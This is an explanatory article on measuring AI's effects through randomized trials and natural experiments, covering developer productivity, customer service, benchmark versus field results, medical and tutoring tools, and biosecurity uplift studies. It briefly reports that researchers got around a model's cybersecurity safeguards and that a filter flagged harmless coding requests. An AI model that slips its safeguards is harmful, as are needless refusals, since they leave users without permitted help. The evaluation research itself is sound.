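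METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but called the data "only very weak evidence" of its size. The missing people and tasks support this conclusion, but the timing problem could bias the estimates in either direction, so neither 18% nor 4% is a firm minimum.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, estimated a 6% speed-up overall, with 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing half benefited like the top of the observed range, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large speed-up and did not offer 20% as a best guess, but the calculation shows that missing data could plausibly hide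 an effect several times larger than the reported one.

### Other designs, and what METR has found since

METR listed six ways to go on, each of which gives something up:

- Shorter, more intensive trials with better pay would improve compliance, but at a higher cost per participant.
- Randomizing developers instead of tasks would stop them from holding tasks back, but more of them would refuse to join if they might have to work without AI throughout. It would also detect effects less well.
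- Giving everyone the same task would settle what goes into the trial, but people would no longer be doing their own work.
- Records of ordinary use are plentiful but lack a control group. Amy Deng of METR has examined 5,305 transcripts of colleagues' work with Claude Code as a way to put an upper limit on the gains.
- Questionnaires are cheap, but they depend on the kind of self-estimate that failed in the first trial.
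- Tests of AI agents working alone need no human volunteers, and so can't measure what the agents do for people.

METR has since piloted a version of the fixed-task design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot used a single task and measured only the gain from a newer model over an older one. Estimating the gain over no AI would still require linking that figure to a trial with a no-AI group.

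In another study, which was not randomized, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment addresses a bigger question than a trial of individual tasks could, but it gives outsiders much less to check.

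### The effect of access and the effect of use

Alibaba had an easier time with its control group because it had built the assistant itself and could withhold it, and nobody in the group had got used to it. The company gave the assistant to 2,895 workers chosen at random, withheld it from 3,045 others for four weeks in early 2024, and then released it to everyone. A company that plans to release a tool in stages can run the same kind of trial at little extra cost if it chooses at random who gets the tool first.

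The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it, and mostly they ignored it. On an average day, workers with access used a suggestion in about 29% of their chats, and 17.9% of them never used one. Ni and colleagues therefore report two effects. The effect of access is the intention-to-treat effect. The effect of use is an estimate of what happened when access led people to use it:

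effect of use = effect of access ÷ difference in use between the groups

Access raised customers' average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. In the data with ratings, access raised the share of chats in which workers used a suggestion by 22.8 percentage points. The effect of using a suggestion is therefore 0.042 ÷ 0.228, or about 0.18 points.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
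|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the whole chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Average rating (1 to 5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customer returns with the same problem within three days | No change | No change |

A manager deciding whether to offer the assistant needs the middle column. The right-hand column shows the effect of going from using suggestions in no chats to using them in all, which only 6.2% of workers with access did. Its estimates also depend on the assumption that access changes nothing unless a worker uses a suggestion. Ni and colleagues found no significant effects among workers who never used one, which is consistent with this assumption. But someone who reads a suggestion and then types the same idea in their own words counts as not having used it. If that happened often, the estimates in the right-hand column are too high.

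Low use can also make a helpful tool look useless. Lobentanzer describes a trial with 238 physicians at UCLA, who used AI note-taking tools in only 30% to 34% of visits. One of the two tools cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%. The other had no significant effect, but its confidence interval ran from a 9.4% decrease to a 5.9% increase, so it may have saved nearly as much time.

### Faster chats, happier customers, the same problems

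Repeat contacts did not fall at Alibaba, even though the trial had enough data to detect a small change. The estimated effect of access was zero with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, so a change of more than about half a point in either direction is very unlikely. There was plenty of room for improvement, since about 38% of chats led to another contact within three days.

Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant did not solve more problems because Alibaba's rules set out which solutions a worker may offer, and the assistant did not change those rules. A customer who wanted a refund that the rules forbid was refused more quickly and perhaps more gracefully, but still had the problem. Alibaba needed to track both ratings and repeat contacts. With ratings alone, it might have concluded that the assistant was solving more problems, and with repeat contacts alone, it would have missed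 a real improvement in customers' experience.

The later Alibaba trial tested an AI system that answered customers directly. As in the earlier trial, the AI shortened chats and had little effect on repeat contacts, but ratings fell substantially for the chats the system was eligible to handle. Both trials took place at the same company and on the same platform, so "AI in customer service" is evidently too broad a description for either result.

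The effects in the earlier trial also varied widely between workers. Ni and colleagues sorted them into fifths by their pre-trial customer ratings. Access to AI assistance raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest, where repeat contacts also rose by 0.9 percentage points. All the workers had been in the job for less than a year, so the top fifth were talented newcomers rather than veterans.

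Disrupted work habits may explain why the assistant made good workers worse. Workers typically handled two or three chats at once, and the assistant helped most at the start of a chat. Top performers who used it spent an estimated 27% longer away from a given customer, though that figure is statistically weak. About half of their switches took them to the opening stage of another chat. Their replies became slower in the later stages, and more customers came back within ten minutes. The researchers found little support for four other explanations, such as harder cases or heavier reliance on bad suggestions. They call the evidence consistent with disrupted habits but do not claim to have proved that explanation.

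The size of the gap between the top and bottom fifths calls for more caution. Workers picked for low ratings in one month tend to do better in the next, because some had just been unlucky, and those picked for high ratings tend to slip. Comparing them with equally rated workers in the control group should remove this effect, known as regression to the mean. Yet ratings in the lowest fifth with access rose by 0.80 points in total, almost exactly the estimated effect of access, which would imply almost no rebound without it. Ratings in the highest fifth fell by only 0.16, less than the estimated drop, which would imply that the best-rated workers would have improved further without access. This comparison is rough, because the statistical model weights workers differently from a simple average, but some of the apparent levelling may be regression to the mean. The rise in repeat contacts is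 less likely to have this problem, because workers were not grouped by that measure.

### Checks for a reader

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a good test of any headline, which is to rewrite it as a sentence that names the people, the kind of access, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. "AI slows programmers down" fails this test because METR's first result was much narrower. Among 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects, permission to use AI tools between February and June 2025 lengthened tasks by 19% (interval 2% to 39%) compared with no generative AI.

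The guidelines group the remaining checks under five principles. Four cover whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, how strong the statistics are, and who the result applies to. The fifth is openness, which means outsiders can see the plan, data and code.

The usual statistical summary is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI had no effect. METR's interval for the first trial implies a p-value of about 0.03, and the p-value for Alibaba's average effect on ratings is about 0.02. Both are below the customary threshold of 0.05 but above the guidelines' 0.005, so they are best treated as suggestive. The drop in the time that Alibaba's workers took to identify a problem easily meets both thresholds. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for repeat studies and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people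 per group. The 0.005 threshold is a sensible way to limit false positives in a young field, but a small organization that adopts it without recruiting more people will miss more real effects.

A reader should then check whether people or tasks are missing, and whether more are missing from one group than from the other. The second METR trial fails this check, and to its credit, METR was the first to say so. It also helps to know who ran the trial. Two of the Alibaba assistant study's six authors work for Alibaba, which had an interest in the outcome, though the study includes the unflattering results along with the good ones. Under the guidelines, researchers should also report harms, including the loss of skills, which a four-week trial is too short to detect.

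The guidelines are new, and nobody has tested whether studies that follow them are more reliable. They respond in part to interviews with 16 people who had run such trials. Many of the difficulties those people had, such as models that change during a study and control group members who get AI elsewhere, have no complete solution.

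## Checking whether benchmark scores predict results in the field

Someone choosing an AI system in 2026 often already uses one and wants to know whether a newer model is worth switching to. The evidence is usually a table of benchmark scores. To test whether those scores predict results in real work, a researcher has to keep the people and the work the same, change only the model, and compare what people achieve.

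Field results can mislead when the models being compared had different users and projects. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, collected 8,686 pull requests from seven Wednesdays in July and August that named either Claude Fable 5 or the lower-scoring Claude Opus 4.8. Within a week, 91.7% of the Opus 4.8 requests had been merged (made part of a project), against 89.2% of the Fable 5 requests. These figures alone would rank the lower-scoring model first. But when Hua compared only requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9, which chance could easily explain. Most of the apparent lead came from differences in who used each model and on which projects.

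Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because a developer may save the hardest jobs for the strongest model. It would be fairer if something other than the developer's judgement determined which model was available.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was disabling Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, for all customers, while its other models stayed available. Chow (2026) reported the shutdown in the South China Morning Post the next day, in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing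 the model’s return*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The reason for the suspension was unrelated to how developers' projects were going, so it makes a good natural experiment.

Most Fable 5 users fell back on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software and each result is checked with the tests from the original fix. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, so the true gap is probably between about 6 and 15 points.

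Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to a developer's work naming the model used. Hua searched GitHub for these lines and found 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and had no Fable 5 requests in the data. Fable 5 accounted for 82.3% of the first group's requests before the suspension, 0.9% during it and 26.9% in the two weeks after access returned.

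Hua then fitted a difference-in-differences model, which in simplified form is

merged = developer's usual rate + that day's rate + β₀ (before release) + β₁ (first access) + β₃ (restored access) + error

The three β terms apply only to the Fable 5 users, and each compares one period with the suspension. The estimated effect of access, which is the average of β₁ and β₃, was +1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Developers with access did not use Fable 5 for every request, so Hua also estimated the effect on requests that did use it, which was +2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

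The term β₀ is a useful check because it should be near zero, since Fable 5 was unavailable both before its release and during the suspension. The estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). This is compatible with zero but larger in size than the effect Hua was looking for, which indicates how noisy the data are.

The restored Fable 5 was also harder to use than the original. Until 7 July, subscribers could use at most half their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic had also added a stricter safety filter, which it said flagged harmless coding requests more often. Requests blocked by the filter went to Opus 4.8. The weeks after 1 July are therefore a weak test of what Fable 5 could do, and the period before the suspension lasted only three days, hardly long enough to learn a new model's strengths.

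### Five ordinary upgrades

Hua repeated the comparison for upgrades that developers chose themselves. For each upgrade, Hua compared the same developers' work with the old model in the week before release and with the new model in the week after. In all, 1,208 developers opened 15,442 pull requests. The last row shows the suspension for comparison.

| Change of model | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro | Change in merge rate | 95% interval |
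|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 points | −4.1 points | −9.7 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.9 |
| All five upgrades | | −0.9 | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Access to Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8 | 10.8 | +1.4 | −1.4 to +4.3 |

The combined estimate gives more weight to the more precise results, and judging by the interval widths, the second and third rows carry about 85% of the weight. Subtracting the change among developers who did not switch gives −1.1 points, with a wider interval of −3.1 to +0.9. Hua left three other upgrades out of the main estimate, and including them moves it to −0.4. A fault in Claude Code also affected the week after Opus 4.7's release. It is hard to find a benefit from the newer models in these figures,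 though none of this suggests that they were worse.

### What a merge can show

The upgrade analysis is informative even though the merge rate had little room to rise. Developers who upgraded had already merged 95% of their requests in the week before, so even a perfect model could have added only 5 points. But if the new models had turned a fifth of the failures into merges, the rate would have risen by 1 point, which is above the top of the interval for the five upgrades. The suspension analysis is less informative. The Fable 5 users merged about 92% of their requests during the suspension, which left 8 points of room, and an effect of 4.3 points would mean that Fable 5 had turned about half of the failures into merges.

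A more important problem is that a merge is weak evidence of the quality of the work. Hua checked who had merged 2,019 of the pull requests and found that developers had merged 95% of their own requests themselves, and that 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore usually means that the developer considered the job finished. A developer whose AI writes working code at the first attempt will merge it, and so will one who spends two hours correcting bad code. Hua also found no clear change in the time from opening a request to merging it, but most of the work is usually done before a developer opens a request.

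Other outcomes had more room to change. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. That interval includes a 10% gain, which would be very valuable to an employer, so the paper's title is stronger than this result supports. The automated checks that run on a pull request are better evidence about quality because they don't depend on the author's opinion. About 19% of the pull requests that ran checks failed at least one, and upgrading changed this rate by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). SWE-Bench Pro also scores code by running tests, so a benchmark gain should have been easiest to see in this outcome.

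Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly give AI agents work that the older model could already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, respondents said they mainly handed over tasks that were easy to check and low-stakes. Developers who upgraded also did not seem to attempt more ambitious work, judging by the length of their descriptions and the share of new features. The explanation fits METR's later pilot, in which people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 on a single demanding task. The benchmark gap between those two models is also much larger, at almost 27 points.

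Hua looked for the model's name in each request's description, but only about 1% of merged Claude Code requests give it there, which limits all of the study's findings. The requests that name the model are merged at a similar rate to other Claude Code requests, but a company whose staff review each other's code may get different results.

### Good medical answers, and what people do with them

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some could use one of three language models, assigned at random, and the rest used any source they liked. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group. Neither medical benchmarks nor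 simulated patients predicted this failure. The participants were not ill, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a medical exam score measures only how a model does when it is given all the facts.

Trained users should find it easier to give a model the right facts. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built an assistant called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes in yellow or red. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Doctors who did not know which visits had involved AI graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

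Those figures come from the main study period, which followed a month of settling in. During that month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Penda sped up the software, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues in acting on red alerts. The intervals for the two periods overlap, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. But the tool ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in both periods, so its benchmark scores could not have predicted any difference.

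OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, employs several of its authors and selected the doctors who graded the notes. Those doctors agreed only modestly with each other about which visits contained errors. They also saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, so some of the improvement may have been in the paperwork rather than the care. When GPT-4.1 was used to grade the notes instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%, compared with 12.7% from the doctors' grades, so a company that relied on automated grading would have reported a larger benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

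A later trial at the same clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was designed to measure patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group. The two groups had very different numbers of patients at some clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

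The notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the figure for treatment plans was similar. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and 1 more. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths. So the better notes may have led to slightly better health, but this trial was too small to confirm it.

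Sometimes a model scores lower in the field than in earlier tests, even on the same measure. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, had reported that its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. Lobentanzer cites an independent check on 38,455 hospital stays that found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold used in that check, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

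### Three tutors, three results

Three randomized trials of AI tutors from 2026 found very different effects. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, studied Khan Academy's online lessons with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils seldom opened the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, found that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

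None of these trials compared a stronger model with a weaker one, so they can't show whether benchmark scores matter for teaching. They also differ in country, age group and outcome. But upgrading a tutor won't help pupils who don't use it, and in Sierra Leone teachers made sure that pupils did.

### Evidence that the model matters

Some experiments have found that better models improve people's work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 language models for a set of professional tasks, and found that each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. In an earlier experiment by Merali, translators worked about 12% faster with a model trained with ten times as much computing power. Merali assigned both the models and the tasks, so these experiments come closer than Hua's to isolating the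 model's effect, but they don't show which tasks people would have chosen to give a better model. Hua also cites a study in which contributions to open-source Python packages rose after an upgrade to GitHub's Copilot assistant in June 2022. The study compared projects rather than developers, so a change in who contributed may account for some of the rise.

The largest field comparison comes from online shops. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 websites that randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different kinds of sales help, or none, between May and September 2026. One group could chat with Javo, a sales agent that its developer had trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, and another with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both agents had the same chat window, tools and instructions, so only the model differed. Among visitors who started a chat,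 Javo's rate of sales, bookings and enquiries was 21.6% higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's (16.9% to 26.3%). Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent.

Tannenbaum is the only author and works for the company that makes Javo, which has an interest in the result. GPT-5.2 was also no longer OpenAI's newest model for much of the trial. If the result holds up, it shows that changing the model alone can affect what people buy, but not that a buyer could have picked the winner from general benchmarks. Javo started as Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, and got its sales skills from later training. Specialized benchmarks may not be enough to choose a model either. Tannenbaum notes that when two simulated customers tested the same models on a sales benchmark, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.24.

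### When scores carry over

A higher benchmark score is most likely to mean better results in the field when the older model often fails at the work and the newer model's output goes more or less directly into the result. Merali's tasks and METR's pilot probably came closer to these conditions than the everyday requests in Hua's data, most of which succeeded anyway. If people have to supply the facts, judge the answer and act on it, a better model may not improve the result.

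In the second Penda trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and rated about 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% in full. A perfect model would add 8 good alerts per 100, but at that rate clinicians would fully follow fewer than 2 of them. If Penda kept the same model and got clinicians to fully follow half of the alerts, they would follow about 28 more good ones per 100. This rough calculation assumes that clinicians follow good and bad alerts equally often, and it ignores the 57% they followed in part. Even so, Penda would probably gain more from coaching clinicians than from a model with a higher score.

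A company can run a similar check before paying for an upgrade. It could collect a few dozen recent jobs on which staff had to correct or abandon the old model's work, then randomly assign each job to the old or the new model. Reviewers who don't know which model was used would then grade the results and record the time spent. If staff struggle to find a few dozen such jobs, the old model already handles most of what they give it, and the company has little to gain from upgrading unless it plans to give the new model harder work.

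## Running an uplift study for dangerous skills

An uplift study estimates how much an AI model would help an attacker by having volunteers attempt a harmless task in place of the dangerous one. Some volunteers use the model, while a control group has internet access but no AI, which shows what people could have done anyway. Researchers rely on these substitutes because they can't recruit people who are planning attacks, give half of them a model and compare the harm, and real attacks are too rare for a natural experiment to show a difference.

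### Volunteers, tasks and controls

Most volunteers are novices, because the main fear is that AI will give rare skills to the many people who lack them. Experts may gain more dangerous abilities from AI, but they are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define for the original research they might attempt.

The choice of task matters just as much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) lists five properties of a good stand-in for a dangerous task. Most importantly, it must be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong. Few people should be able to do it without AI, so that there is room to measure an improvement. It should require skills that a particular kind of attacker would need. It should split into stages, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Finally, an instrument should be able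 to measure success, so that the result doesn't depend on an observer's opinion.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from a research group called Active Site, was the largest published laboratory trial when it appeared in February 2026. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial does not cause disease. The instructions gave goals but no methods.

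The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have internet access and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI on their laptops and on the network. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

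The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%). That difference was not quite statistically significant overall. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but excluding the others may have introduced a selection effect.

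AI seems to have helped people get further even when they didn't finish a task. Hong and colleagues recorded 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the comparison group. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

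Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### What the null result rules out

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough. The tasks turned out to be much harder than that. The usual sample-size formula, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, shows what it would have taken to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

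n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868] ÷ 0.066² ≈ 320 people per group

The trial had about a quarter of that number, so it was more likely to miss a doubling than to detect one. It had a better chance of detecting a large jump, such as a rise of 15 percentage points. Detecting that would have taken about 80 people per group, close to the number it had.

The main outcome alone is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, to about 17%. Pooling the tasks makes it less plausible that AI greatly worsens performance, but the upper limit stays at 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a tripling, but only weak evidence against a doubling.

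Neither figure translates directly into the risk of an attack. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attack harder. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, puts its cost at $1.9 million in a post for METR (2026), or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million, but it could cost less because Righetti says most of the costs are fixed. Righetti considers experienced staff scarcer than money, because the trial took four people more than a year.

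An easier task would also help. If 20% of people could finish it without AI, about 80 per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues instead advise choosing a task that almost nobody can do unaided, but this works well only if AI helps a great deal. Recording intermediate steps is a reasonable compromise, because a study can then detect a modest effect even with a hard task.

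### Four times as accurate at a computer

A computer-based study from the same month found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and they typically did one task, either with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

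The two studies can both be right, because they measured different things. A novice working on a computer-based problem can get full marks by copying a correct answer from the model, and the models working alone often did better than the novices they were assisting. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the model's advice. The largest possible ratio also differs between the studies. Since 55.3% of Hong's control group succeeded at growing cells, even a perfect assistant could have multiplied that rate by at most about 1.8.

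*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is probably true, but a lack of laboratory skill was not the only problem in Hong's trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In one task, participants had to work out from supplied data which materials belonged together, a step that needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several options. Only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded.

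The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) calculated from the original count. The higher figure is a best case because people who chose correctly may also have worked more carefully. Even so, wrong advice from the models clearly held people back, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes.

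AI failed at a computer-based step in the laboratory but did well on computer-based questions elsewhere. People probably didn't give the models all the facts they needed, as in Bean and colleagues' medical trial, and the mid-2025 models handled badly written requests poorly.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest form of biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. They base this argument on laboratory experience rather than a trial. Staff of the biosecurity organization SecureBio contributed to this article, the reanalysis and the computer-based study, so the three are not fully independent.

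### Nine difficulties and nine remedies

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, in fields from biology to law. The median study had 110 participants. The paper lists nine difficulties and nine remedies drawn from the interviews, and the table pairs each difficulty with the remedies that fit it best.

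| Difficulty | How it arises | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic measures | A study can test only a few of the routes an attacker might take | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Choice of control | Ordinary software now contains AI | Agreed conventions for controls and baselines |
| Recruitment | Attackers won't volunteer, and experts are expensive | Natural experiments, such as staged releases; AI agents as participants in pilot runs |
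| Varying skill with AI | The same model helps some people much more than others | Measure skill, train everyone, or adjust for differences |
| Changing models | A developer may update the model or its filters during the study | Fixed, labelled versions |
| Contamination and spillover | Controls use AI or pick up ideas from people who do | Blocking, monitoring and separating the groups |
| Expectations | Participants know whether they have AI, which may change how they work | Further analysis after the study |
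| Secrecy | Security and business concerns keep methods out of print | Advisory boards, and fuller reports for approved readers |
| Interpretation over time | Results for one model inform decisions about later ones | Shared tasks and baselines, so that results can be compared |

Most of these remedies need cooperation between organizations, and Paskov and colleagues did not test whether any of them works.

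**Changing models.** Paskov and colleagues rate changes to the model as the only difficulty without a good precedent in other kinds of trial. While planning a cybersecurity study, one interviewee noticed that the same model had started to refuse many more requests. If an update reaches every participant at once, the comparison with the control group stays fair, but the result describes a mixture of versions. If it reaches some participants before others, people in the same group receive different treatments. The AI group in Hong's trial gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended.

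**Contaminated controls.** The control group in an uplift study can easily cheat because almost anyone can open a chatbot, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Suppose AI doubles completion from 6.6% to 13.2%, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it with the same benefit. The control group's rate rises to 7.9%, and the trial needs about 530 people per group instead of 320. In Hong's trial, four of the 76 controls admitted occasionally using AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Some of Paskov's interviewees suggest an amnesty after the study, so that people can confess without losing their pay. Paying for success makes volunteers try harder, as an attacker would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

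Even with a sound control group, a study that compares a new model only with an existing one can miss risk that accumulates across releases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a planning exercise in which ten people used Beam and ten used another model, Kimi K3. Reflection, the company behind Beam, wanted to know how much danger its release would add to what was already available. The result was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 20 people. If five successive models each made novices 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the model before, small trials would probably miss each increase, yet novices would end up about 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Including a group without AI would reveal this total increase.

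**Varying skill with AI.** One interviewee expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI now but much more after six months of practice. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though a picture might have helped a model spot what was going wrong. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have changed the result. Researchers need to decide whether to measure what people can do with a model today or what they could do after a few years of learning to use it. Training participants thoroughly brings a study closer to measuring the second but overstates the present risk.

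### Describing uplift or deciding about it

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift studies should test hypotheses. In their pilot, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed every stage at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the same four people would have succeeded in either group, chance would still put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped volunteers who were stuck, which makes the groups even harder to compare.

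The researchers learned more from watching participants. An early version of the study used a model with voice and video, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Such confusion suggested that having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating laboratory equipment could be a safeguard. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and settings vary too much for a single yes-or-no test, and that regulators and designers don't currently need one.

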